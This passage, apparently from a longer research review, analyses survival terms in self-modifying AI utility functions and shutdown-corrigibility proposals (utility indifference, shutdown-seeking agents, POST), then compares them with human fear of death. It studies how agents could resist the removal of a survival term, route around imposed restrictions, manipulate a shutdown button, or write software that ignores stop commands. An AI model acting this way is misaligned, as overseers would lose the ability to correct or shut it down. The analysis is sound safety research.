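### Competition that favors survival

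A preprint of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an environment in which agents might sacrifice nearly all their original goals. Many agents compete for resources they need to survive, and a slight disadvantage is fatal. They all have the same technology and do not coordinate to limit the competition.

Suppose each agent gives a fraction $p$ of its utility function's weight to goals that make others treat it well, such as loyalty to allies, and the rest to its original goals. Agents with a higher $p$ get more resources. If many agents are close to starvation, each must match the highest $p$ around it, so $p$ rises toward 1. Miller and colleagues compare this to a perfectly competitive market, where competition eliminates firms' profits. A paperclip maximizer would probably keep a small weight on paperclips, because it would have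 accepted each edit only if it expected the edit to lead to more paperclips.

They describe the result as a utility function "optimized for survival", but such a function may contain no survival term. A function that rewards only loyalty might keep an agent running longer than one that rewards staying on, because allies prefer loyal partners. In this argument, competition removes the agents whose goals make them fail, and the remaining agents need not value survival for its own sake. If the agents could agree on an upper limit for $p$, they would keep more of their original goals, although each would be tempted to exceed the limit where only one neighbor could see it do so.

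### Whether the term lasts

An agent that can add a survival term can also delete it, but a realistic agent has a reason to keep it, because its present values include the term. In the first example, the agent with a penalty of 15 values the safe plan at 4. If it deleted the penalty, its later self would take the risky plan, which is worth only 2.5 under the function that includes the penalty. So it keeps the penalty, although deleting it would be a gain of 6 under its original values.

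A realistic agent that adds a survival term by mistake will protect the term and resist designers who try to remove it. An ignorant agent places no value on adding or deleting the term, so it might do either at random.

A hedonistic agent removes the penalty. With it, the best available score is 4, and without it, the best score is 10.

The form of the term matters to a hedonistic agent in a way it doesn't to a realistic one. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.3 per step and a shutdown penalty of 3 lead to the same choices at $\gamma = 0.9$. Over a life of ten steps, though, the bonus adds about 1.95 to the agent's total, while the penalty subtracts about 1.05. A hedonistic agent compares these totals, so it would add the bonus and delete the penalty. It would gain just as much from the same bonus for anything else it was sure to do. Once it has installed the constant maximum of Theorem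 14, no bonus can raise its score.

A realistic agent keeps a survival term only if the term is part of its utility function. If the hyperbolic agent had installed a separate rule, "take the safe plan", without changing its utility function, then two steps before the choice it would prefer the risky plan and delete the rule. If it had instead added a shutdown penalty of 10 to its utility function, it would still prefer the safe plan at that point and would keep the penalty.

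This makes a temporary survival term hard to arrange. Miller and colleagues consider an agent that changes its utility function and hides a virus near its code to restore the old one later. By then, the agent would not want to go back, and it would spend resources looking for the virus because it would suspect that an earlier version of itself had done something like this. An agent that planned to drop its survival term at step 100 would face the same difficulty, because at step 50 it would value survival after step 100 and cancel the plan. It could avoid the conflict by writing the term to penalize only shutdowns before step 100. It would then have no reason at step 50 to extend the term.

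An agent that approves each edit by its current values can still end up with very different values after several edits. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximizer, and both adopt the two goals in equal parts. A more powerful agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. A survival term could disappear in the same way, if the agent first reduced the term's weight to make room for an ally's goals and later gave it up entirely in another bargain.

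To prevent this, they suggest that each edit include a heavy penalty for any later edit that would score worse under the earlier utility function. An agent that did this every time would accept a change only if it scored no worse under all its past utility functions. That would stop the agent from trading away a survival term, but it would also preserve a term that no longer served its purpose, because deleting it would always score worse under the function that contained it.

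An agent can also leave the term in place and avoid its effect. Omohundro discusses designers who try to stop a system from improving itself by giving it a "revulsion" to changes in its own source code. He expects the system to look for ways around the revulsion. It could build another agent to do the improved computation, or add a layer of software on top of its code and edit only that layer. A badly written survival term has the same weakness. If the term rewards the agent for keeping a certain process running, the agent could leave that process idling on a spare computer and take any risk with the rest of itself.

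Agents like those that run on OpenClaw don't fit any of the three definitions neatly. Such an agent could write "keep yourself running" into its SOUL.md and delete the line the next day. Whether the line stays depends on the language model that reads the file, and the model's tendencies come mostly from training, which the agent cannot change by editing text. The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will keep the line or that it will delete it, because nobody has shown that such a model evaluates edits by a fixed utility function.

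## Making shutdown neutral or welcome instead

The agent with a delusion box protects itself because its reward stops at shutdown. An agent that can rewrite its whole evaluation could remove that loss by scoring shutdown as perfect, and would then have no reason to protect itself. If it is already scoring every other outcome as perfect, it has no obvious reason to make shutdown an exception.

This objection is correct for a hedonistic agent with full access to its own values. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, a reward function that gives 1 per step until shutdown is worth about 5.3, while one that keeps giving 1 after shutdown is worth 10. The hedonistic agent therefore prefers the second function. The two are equally good only if the agent is certain to survive.

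Many agents can alter only their reward channel. The delusion box can change the reward number in each input, but it cannot supply an input after shutdown. It also cannot change the planner's rule for adding up future rewards, which counts missing rewards as zero. The argument that self-modifying agents will value their own survival therefore holds for agents that can modify only part of themselves, but fails for hedonistic agents that can modify every part.

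Partial access can also lead an agent to welcome shutdown. Suppose a hedonistic agent can edit the score for shutdown but not the reward for its work, which is 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. Setting the shutdown score to 10 makes shutdown the best outcome available, so the agent makes the edit and then shuts down.

A realistic agent would usually reject these edits, because a later self that didn't object to shutdown would give up work the present self values. It might accept one to reassure people, as the paperclip machine did when it changed its goals. If showing people that it was indifferent to shutdown raised the machine's chance of staying on from 10% to 70%, its expected output would rise from 10 paperclips to 70.

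### Three scores for shutdown

An edit can make shutdown worth less than continued operation, the same, or more. In the table, continued operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth a fixed 4, 10 or 16.

| Score for shutdown | Staying on is free | Staying on costs 1 | Others want the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (below) | Stays on | Stays on | Gives up as much as 6 to prevent it |
| 10 (equal) | Has no preference | Shuts down | Gives up nothing to prevent it |
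| 16 (above) | Shuts down | Shuts down | Cooperates, and would give up as much as 6 to bring it about |

The middle row shows that a fixed tie is fragile. A loss of 1 lowers the value of staying on to 9, and the agent shuts down. If that value rose by 1 instead, the agent would have a reason to resist.

An agent that gives every outcome the maximum score doesn't have this problem, because nothing can lower its score. Its options stay tied in all three situations, but it has no reason to do any work. Designers want an agent that cares about its work and is neutral only about whether it stays on.

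### Utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, look for a utility function with this combination. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
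3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. A normal utility function $U_N$ scores the outcome if nobody presses it, and a shutdown utility function $U_S$ scores the outcome if somebody does. In the simplest version, $U_S$ gives a fixed score $c$ for shutting down. The agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if $c$ is too low (Theorem 1), or more likely if $c$ is too high (Theorem 2).

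For example, suppose that the agent's work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 1 of the value of its work, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Lowering it is better than leaving it alone when

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c > 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c, \quad \text{which gives} \quad c < 7.75$$

The same calculation shows that raising the chance is better when $c$ exceeds 10.25. Between these two figures, the agent leaves the button alone. If the agent loses only 0.1 by interfering, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. As this loss approaches zero, $c$ has to match the value of the work exactly.

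A fixed score also goes out of date. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery, which makes its normal goal worth far more and gives it a new incentive to prevent shutdown. They therefore adapt a technique from Stuart Armstrong, called utility indifference, that adds a correction to the score after a press. For a first action $a$, the correction is

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

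The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1, the correction is 9, and the agent expects 10 either way. If a lottery win raises the value of work to 50, the correction rises to 49.

After a press, the agent acts exactly as it would to maximize $U_S$, because the correction does not depend on its final action (Theorem 3). Before a press, it will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). It chooses its first action as if it pursued only the normal goal and believed that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5).

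That last property leads to a strange behavior that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 given no press. The correction would give it the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

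By the same reasoning, the agent would remove a mechanism that pressed the button after heads. It therefore violates the second and third conditions despite Theorem 4, which covers only actions that reduce normal utility given no press. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might instead evaluate what would happen if nobody pressed the button, without treating the lack of a press as evidence about the coin, but they leave that idea for later work.

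### Agents whose only goal is shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the third row of the table as a safety measure. The agent's only final goal is to be off, and its designers make it useful by putting obstacles between it and that goal. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a locked safe and give the agent access once it has completed enough tasks. If the agent learned to open the safe by itself, it would turn itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for a dangerous capability.

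Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use below some threshold and reward the agent in training each time it presses a shutdown button. Training could still produce the wrong goal. An agent that came to value pressing the button might disconnect it so that it could keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson mention a possible alternative, negative rewards, which would make shutdown attractive through the reward-shift effect.

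They also argue that the goal of being shut down avoids "entrenchment", in which an agent keeps working after it has succeeded. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them. Even at 99.999% confidence, it has a reason to make more or count them again. A successful shutdown ends this activity. The agent also cannot wrongly believe that it has shut down, since it must be running to believe anything. It could still take excessive precautions beforehand if it expected only one chance to shut down. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might also set up defenses against a permanent one.

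The main objection, which comes from Theorem 2, is that an agent that wants to be off may do harm to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such a failure ends with the agent off, so designers can learn from it and change the environment. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power almost to zero but delays the full shutdown it wants.

Suppose shutdown is worth 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent can earn shutdown in ten steps by working or provoke it in two by misbehaving. Working is worth 0.35 and misbehaving 0.81. If misbehavior led to full shutdown only after twenty steps, it would be worth 0.12, and the agent would work. Delaying shutdown in this way depends on the agent's impatience and on designers who can contain it during the delay. It also doesn't undo harm the agent caused before the designers responded, so it is a convincing solution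 only where early failures are small.

### Preferences only between futures of equal length

Another approach drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths.

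Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them. A POST agent that wants paperclips always chooses 5 paperclips over 4 when the two lives are the same length. But it chooses randomly between a long life with 4 paperclips and a short life with 4, 5 or 500.

This neutrality differs from ordinary indifference, in which any small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. No single utility scale can represent this neutrality, since the long life would need the same score as two short lives with different scores. A lottery win does not end the agent's neutrality because its preferences are incomplete.

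An agent that chose randomly between allowing and resisting shutdown would still be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent never completely rules out any length of time before shutdown, so its actions differ only in how likely they make each length. He adds the principle that an agent with no preference between outcomes will not give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, a person with no preference among ice cream flavors wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.

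From these assumptions he proves a result called Neutrality. If one action is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent takes it regardless of how the two actions affect the chance of each length. His example gives a paperclip maker this choice:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown follows step 1 | Paperclips if shutdown follows step 2 | Expected paperclips |
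|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. The neutral agent allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip at each length.

With further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. The agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length of its life, ignoring how likely each length is. This allows it to invest. Suppose it could live for one step or two, and must choose between earning \$1 at the first step and earning \$3 at the second. The first option earns \$1 for either length, which adds up to 2. The second earns nothing in the short life and \$3 in the long one, which adds up to 3, so the agent chooses the second. Designers can also give some lengths more weight. Thornley sees this as an advantage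 over agents that act as if shutdown will never come, since those agents would start a long project even if they were almost certain to be shut down before it produced any benefit.

A neutral agent can still protect itself from accidents. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, which is narrower than the definition in the formal work on death. A robot destroyed by a car has received no signal, so the accident makes its life worse without changing the length of that life in his sense. The robot would therefore wait for a gap in traffic before crossing, but would not give anything up to delay the signal.

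Neutrality can also make an agent reckless. In another example, legal work earns \$1 and leaves a 1% chance of shutdown before the next step, while theft earns \$2 and raises that chance to 99%. Surviving to the next step brings a further \$100. Work has an expected total of \$100 and theft only \$3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns \$1 more than work if both end in shutdown, and \$1 more if neither does. Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. That is a good answer for mistakes whose harm people can tolerate once.

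Neutrality doesn't apply when an agent can resist shutdown without setting back its goals. Thornley thinks this is rare, because resistance nearly always uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on those goals. But an agent with a working delusion box can do it, since it can receive the maximum reward while it works on its defenses. For any given running time, it then earns the same reward whether it allows or resists shutdown, so a POST agent would choose between the two at random. The proposal therefore offers the least protection against an agent that has already maximized its reward.

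Thornley and coauthors have trained simple reinforcement learning agents to satisfy POST. They give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent therefore learns to choose lengths at random. Thornley reports that the method works well in that setting.

### Whether these attitudes survive self-modification

A hedonistic agent that has given every outcome the maximum score has nothing to gain from another edit, so it stays indifferent to shutdown. Whether an agent that judges edits by its present values also stays indifferent depends on what counts as a loss under those values.

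A realistic agent whose goal is shutdown has a reason to keep that goal, because without it the agent would be less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may therefore resist people who try to give it a different goal. They expect such an agent to build assistants that also seek shutdown, since it would face the same safety problems as human designers. That expectation seems too strong, because an agent whose goal is only its own shutdown has no reason to care what its assistants do afterwards.

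Utility indifference gives a self-modifying agent a reason to stay neutral about whether its shutdown button is pressed, because a later self that tried to prevent a press would waste effort that could go to the normal goal. But it gives the agent no reason to preserve its ability to shut down after a press. Soares and colleagues prove this in Theorem 6 and illustrate it with an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery.

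Suppose that software which stops the machines on command allows work worth 10, while software that ignores the command allows work worth 10.01. If the shutdown button is pressed, $U_S$ gives the obedient version 1 and the disobedient version −1,000. Corrections of 9 and 1,010.01 bring the totals to 10 and 10.01, so the agent chooses the disobedient version for a gain of 0.01. The same reasoning applies when it rewrites its own code. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's original version avoids this fault but still leads to bad gambles, while Thornley thinks that Armstrong's agents have the fault too.

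One possible repair gives the two cases fixed weights, for example 75% to $U_N$ given no press and 25% to $U_S$ given a press, however likely a press is. The obedient software then scores 7.75 and the other software about −242, so the agent gives something up to keep its ability to stop. But the agent can still benefit from managing the news, because the arm that presses the button after tails still raises its expected $U_N$ given no press from 5 to 10.

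A POST agent has a different weakness. Because its preferences are incomplete, a series of trades can leave it worse off. It might swap a long life with 5 paperclips for a short life, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the short life for a long one with 4. Each trade is acceptable to the agent, but after both it has lost a paperclip. The agent could prevent this by completing its preferences, but that would end its neutrality. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for his purposes designers only need an agent that can do it.

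In simple cases, neutrality also gives the agent a reason to stay neutral. Suppose the paperclip maker could turn itself into an ordinary maximizer just before the choice in the table. Its later self would resist shutdown and so make one fewer paperclip at each length. The present agent therefore rejects the edit and would give up anything less than one paperclip to prevent it.

That reason can fail when the agent expects news. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent earns \$1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin flip decides whether a third step would pay \$3 or nothing. If the agent learns that the third step would pay \$3, it has an 80% chance of being shut down before that step. It could lower that chance to 20% by arranging in advance to resist shutdown only after this good news. Good news would then be more common among lives that last three steps, raising their average total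 from \$2.50 to \$3.33, while the total for two-step lives would stay at \$2. An agent that follows Neutrality+ would accept the arrangement if it cost less than about \$0.42 at the first step.

Thornley expects such commitments to take a lot of resources, and notes that designers can make them take more. He also argues that a neutral agent would use the method that took the fewest resources, which people would probably notice, and that its best edit would often be to make itself shut down after any news but the best. These replies are weaker for an agent that can rewrite its own values with almost no effort. Such an agent could start out neutral about shutdown and, before the coin landed, give its later self a reason to resist.

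## How a survival term differs from human fear of death

An agent that can edit its own values can make shutdown count as a loss, a gain or neither with a single change. People cannot edit their fear of death this way. They inherited it from ancestors who could not reason about death, and it often persists in people who have found good arguments against it. A survival term can produce some of the same behavior, such as avoiding danger, but it need not have the same origin or be as hard to change.

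### Why evolution builds in fear

An animal can learn to avoid a plant that makes it sick because it survives the sickness, but it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose an animal needs five encounters with a predator to learn to run away. If each encounter has a 1% chance of killing it, it has a 95% chance of living long enough to learn. If each has a 50% chance, it has only a 3% chance. An animal that fears the predator from birth does not need these encounters, so selection favors inborn fear most strongly where a danger is usually fatal.

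An animal can't learn from its own death, so it relies on pain and alarm, which come while it can still act. A mouse can run from a looming shadow without any concept of death. Young animals also learn fears from others, mainly from their parents and later from their peers. Sanchez and colleagues based their fear signal on this social learning.

Researchers can use learning agents to simulate how fear evolves in animals. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates a flat world where circular agents look for food. Each agent gains energy by eating and loses it over time and by moving. Low energy makes an agent more likely to die, and high energy makes it more likely to produce a child. The child inherits its parent's reward function with random changes, but its neural network starts from scratch, so it inherits none of its parent's skills.

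The reward function had one weight for eating and one for moving, both starting near zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. Eating became rewarding in every run. Moving became slightly unpleasant in three runs, like fatigue, and strongly rewarding in the other two. The researchers guess that a liking for movement helps newborns start exploring before they find food. In a smaller world with denser food, the reward for eating stayed small because agents survived easily without it.

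This reward function has no term for staying alive. The agents sought food because it was rewarding, and those that found it rewarding left more descendants.

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators that kill prey by touching them with their mouths. The reward at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

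where $n$ is the number of items eaten and $m$ the effort of moving. The two $s$ terms give the closeness of the nearest visible prey and predator, from 0 for out of sight to 1 for touching. Agents inherit all four weights. A negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ counts as fear. If it is −20, for example, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 lowers the agent's reward by 1 per step.

Fear of predators dominated in three of the five main runs, each of which covered nearly 500 generations of prey. In the other two, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding and also evolved a strong liking for each other's company. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made individual escape less necessary. These two runs support the claim that fear is one of several inborn defenses that can work, which is weaker than Kanagawa and Doya's claim that an innate fear of predators is necessary for survival.

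Both defenses appeared in one run. About halfway through, the prey split into a lineage that kept to larger groups and a more solitary one that turned away more sharply from nearby predators. The more solitary lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. In other experiments, giving predators wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch, led to stronger fear. With more food, most prey lost their fear, although extinctions left only 5 of those 13 runs to analyze.

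The researchers also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. The agents did not evolve a fear of pitfalls. In all five runs without an extinction, they came to like the sight of pitfalls, probably because uneaten food collected around them. Some agents survived three or four collisions.

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunters may be a primary source of fear. The pitfalls they compared with hunters were stationary, usually survivable, constant in number and close to food, so the comparison cannot show which feature of a hunter matters. The agents also had no equivalent of pain. Losing energy did not lower their reward, so a collision gave them no direct reason to avoid the next one.

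The fear that evolved in the prey penalizes the sight of a predator rather than death, so it is not a survival term. If a frightened prey agent could switch off its own vision, its reward would rise just before a predator ate it. Penalties on predicted danger, such as the one Lipton and colleagues used, resemble the evolved fear in this respect. An agent with a survival term gains nothing by blinding itself if it forecasts what would happen next.

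### Reasons to go on at maximum reward

Explaining where the fear of death comes from leaves open whether death is worth fearing. Philosophers have given several answers, and each has a consequence for an agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum of 1 per step.

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because everything good or bad for a person lies in experience, which death ends. We never exist at the same time as our death, so he thought it foolish to dread something that will not trouble us when it comes.

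Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we feel nothing once we are dead. Nothing good or bad happens to an agent after shutdown either, but an agent that adds up reward still has a reason to avoid it, because shutdown stops the total from growing. Epicurus also held, in the *Principal Doctrines*, that pleasure reaches its limit once pain is gone, and that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time. An agent built on this view might score a life by its average reward instead of its total. At a constant reward of 1, the average is 1 after three steps and after three thousand, so the agent would have no reason to keep running.

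Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) contains the best-known modern reply to Epicurus. Nagel argues that death is bad for a person because it deprives them of the goods a longer life would have contained. A loss can be bad for someone who never experiences it, as when friends betray a person who never finds out. On this account, shutdown is bad for the agent if further reward is good for it.

Another of Nagel's examples casts doubt on how good that reward is for the agent. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He now has everything he wants, yet Nagel considers the injury a serious misfortune for him. An agent that gave up a worthwhile task for a constant reward is in a similar position. If the comparison holds, the agent lost most of what it had to lose when it edited itself, and a later shutdown takes away little more.

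In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams asks what gives a person a reason to stay alive. He points out that people want some things only on the condition that they will be alive. Someone may want to be warm and well fed if they live through the winter, but this gives them no reason to live through it. Other desires, such as a wish to finish a book or to see a child grow up, do not depend on that condition. Williams calls these categorical desires, and they give a person a reason to go on living because death would frustrate them.

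Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who has used an elixir to stay 42 for three centuries. She has become bored and indifferent, so she refuses to take it again and dies. Williams concluded that an endless life would eventually become intolerable for anyone with a recognizably human character.

A reward of 1 per step can express two types of desire. If the agent maximizes its total reward, it wants more rewarded steps, and shutdown frustrates that desire. If it wants only for every step it runs to be rewarded, shutdown does not frustrate the desire, and the agent has no reason to continue. A fixed reward does not fade with repetition, so boredom would not weaken either desire.

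A survival term would give the agent a categorical desire whose only object is its own operation. Someone who wants to live in order to finish a book can spend the time working on it, but an agent that has only the survival term would have no use for more time except to secure still more.

Whether the agent has a reason to continue existing depends on how its utility function adds up value over time. People have no written utility function to consult or change, so they can find Epicurus's argument against fearing death convincing and still be afraid.

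### How far people can edit the fear

Tomasik (2014) suggests a reason why animals rarely fake their own rewards. An animal's beliefs depend on connections in its brain, and no neural pathway lets it adjust those connections at will. An animal running from a predator cannot easily persuade itself that it is relaxing on a beach. Belief in heaven can make death less frightening, but nobody can adopt the belief by willpower alone. Evolution also works against common shortcuts. If animals often come across a drug that imitates reward, selection will eventually favor those that find it less rewarding.

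Sanchez and colleagues describe a similar limit for fear. People and other animals cannot consciously start or stop acquiring a fear, and may come to fear something they know is harmless. They can reduce the response afterwards by reasoning about the danger.

Buddhist philosophers and the British philosopher Derek Parfit make a well-known argument against the fear of death. They deny that a single unchanging self persists through life, and conclude that death should matter less to us. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* notes that even if this attitude is rational, whether it consoles anyone is an empirical question.

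In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this with Tibetan monastics, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. The monastics had clearly accepted the doctrine. They rated their connection to their future selves at 6 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the Americans. Every monastic answered zero when asked about themselves in five years, and 95% said they used the doctrine to cope with death.

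The researchers then gave 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, a questionnaire about the prospect of dying in a year. The monastics scored 5.74 out of 7 for fear of self-annihilation, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty Buddhist scholars, answering as a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. The difference was specific to fear of self-annihilation, since the monastics' total score for all fears about death was similar to that of most other groups.

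In a further task, participants imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. If they declined it, the dose would go to a stranger with the same disease. Among the monastics, 72% kept the dose even if it would have given the stranger more than five years, compared with between 26% and 34% in the other groups that did this task.

Nichols and colleagues think that the training changed the monastics' explicit beliefs but left their instinctive sense of self in place. Memories of one's own past keep producing that sense, whatever one believes. The doctrine may even have increased their fear of death, by removing the belief in a self that outlasts death while leaving the sense of one that exists until then. That explanation fits a little awkwardly with the monastics' belief in an afterlife, which was as strong as that of the other religious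 groups. Buddhist philosophers hold that only prolonged meditation can remove the instinctive sense of self. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study did not test this.

The monastics may also have misread the questionnaire. On the original scale, 1 meant a statement of fear was "totally correct" and 7 meant it was "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics had read the scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. The medicine task makes a misreading less likely, because its answers did not use the scale. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnography of Tibetan Buddhist practice, suggests that fear need not mean the training failed. It describes practitioners who fear death because they understand it closely, and who use it as a subject for meditation.

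Drugs may reduce the fear of death even where argument does not. Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, studied 51 patients with life-threatening cancer and symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each patient took one high dose and one very low dose of psilocybin, the active compound in some hallucinogenic mushrooms, about five weeks apart and in random order. The high dose reduced anxiety about death as well as depression and general anxiety. Six months later these changes remained, and about 80% of patients still had clinically significant improvements in depression and anxiety.

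By the six-month follow-up, the patients had received both doses, so there was no longer an untreated group for comparison. The researchers told patients and staff little about the doses, to keep their expectations from affecting the results. But the staff in the room rated the drug's overall effect at 2.9 out of 4 after the high dose and 1.4 after the low one, so many people could probably tell which dose had been given.

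A smaller trial, *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression*, compared psilocybin with niacin in 29 cancer patients, who also received psychotherapy. Patients had better attitudes toward death 6.5 months later. In both trials, patients who had a stronger mystical experience tended to benefit more, and the researchers concluded that much of the drug's effect came through that experience.

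The later evidence is limited. *Pharmacological Management of Anxiety in End‐of‐Life Care*, a systematic review, includes only three psilocybin studies, one with 12 patients. *Psychedelics for Cancer Pain and Associated Psychological Distress* reports a pilot study of group therapy with psilocybin, in which another 12 patients had more positive attitudes to death after two weeks and six months. Even if the effect is real, patients have much less control than a self-modifying agent, because they cannot choose which fear the drug will reduce or by how much.

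### Fear and survival term compared

| | Human fear of death | Survival term |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural selection, and learning from others | A designer, an accident of training or the agent's own edit |
| Felt emotion | Yes | None required |
| Access | Indirect and imprecise | Direct, if the agent can edit its utility function |
| Distant death | Often out of mind, but can cause lasting dread | Counts for less with each step of delay |
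| Immediate death | Alarm, which can help or disable | Counts almost in full |
| Pausing, copying and restoring | No everyday equivalent except sleep | Depends on what the term counts |

In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher gives his robot vacuum cleaner as an example of a machine without emotion, which returns to its charger without any sign of panic. He argues that because planning requires a sense of time, a highly intelligent machine would realize that it must stop existing some day. It would also need feelings to fear that day.

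Fear can affect both what a person chooses and how well they act. Fisher notes that some fear helps soldiers keep their heads down, while extreme fear is debilitating. Raising the shutdown penalty of an agent that calculates expected utility makes it too cautious, but no worse at calculating. With a penalty of 1,000,000, it would give up as much as 10 points of other reward to reduce its risk of shutdown by a thousandth of a percentage point.

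Discounting makes a shutdown penalty count steadily more as shutdown gets closer. The fear that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's prey also grew as the predator came closer, but it was zero when the predator was out of sight, however likely an attack was. People can think about dangers they cannot see, although Fisher observes that adults seldom consider that they might not wake up the next morning.

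Human fear of death may resemble a survival term in being weaker when there is less time to lose. Among the Hindus and Americans whom Nichols and colleagues surveyed, fear of self-annihilation fell with age, by about 0.03 points per year for the Americans, or 1.2 points over 40 years. The survey found no such decline among Buddhists. It asked everyone about dying in one year, so older people usually had fewer years to lose. A survival bonus likewise makes shutdown a smaller loss for an agent with less time left. With a bonus of 0.3 per step at $\gamma = 0.9$, immediate shutdown is a loss of 1.95 for an agent with ten steps left and 2.98 for one with fifty.

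Fear and the survival term differ most when nothing can prevent death. If shutdown will come at step 100 whatever the agent does, the penalty for shutdown lowers every plan's score by the same amount and changes no decision. But a person with incurable cancer may spend months dreading death.

According to terror management theory, from social psychology, knowing that death is inevitable affects people even when they are safe, and reminders of death make them defend their culture's values more strongly. In an experiment by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues (1994), American students who had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States over one who criticized it. *Many Labs 4* (2022), by Richard Klein and colleagues, repeated the experiment at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and did not find the effect, with or without advice from the original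 researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. This result weakens the evidence that a brief reminder of death changes people's attitudes, but it does not show that people are unafraid of death.

### Pausing, copying and restoring

A person's death is one permanent event. Nagel thought that suspended animation would not in itself be a misfortune if the person later resumed a life of normal length. Operators can routinely stop a program, run it in two places or return it to an earlier state. Fisher suggests that a machine's fear of death might become a fear of not being backed up, or of not being turned on again. He thinks backups call for good engineering, while being turned on again is a matter of trust in the people who control the machine.

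The wording of a survival term determines whether it gives an agent a reason to resist being paused. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 receives a bonus of 0.3 for each step it runs, and an operator wants to pause it for ten steps. If steps are counted by an outside clock, the agent loses 1.95 in discounted bonuses, so it has a reason to resist. If the agent counts and discounts only the steps it runs for, it loses nothing.

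If an agent has a backup, shutting it down might not end it permanently. With a penalty of 20 for permanent shutdown and a 95% chance that someone will restore the agent, the expected penalty for switching it off is 1. This doesn't include the loss of everything the agent had learned since the backup was made. Whether a running copy would satisfy the survival term depends on whether the term's rule for identity counts the copy as the same agent. Designers can choose these conditions in advance, but nobody knows whether a person with a reliable backup would stop fearing death.

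### Giving machines a body to lose

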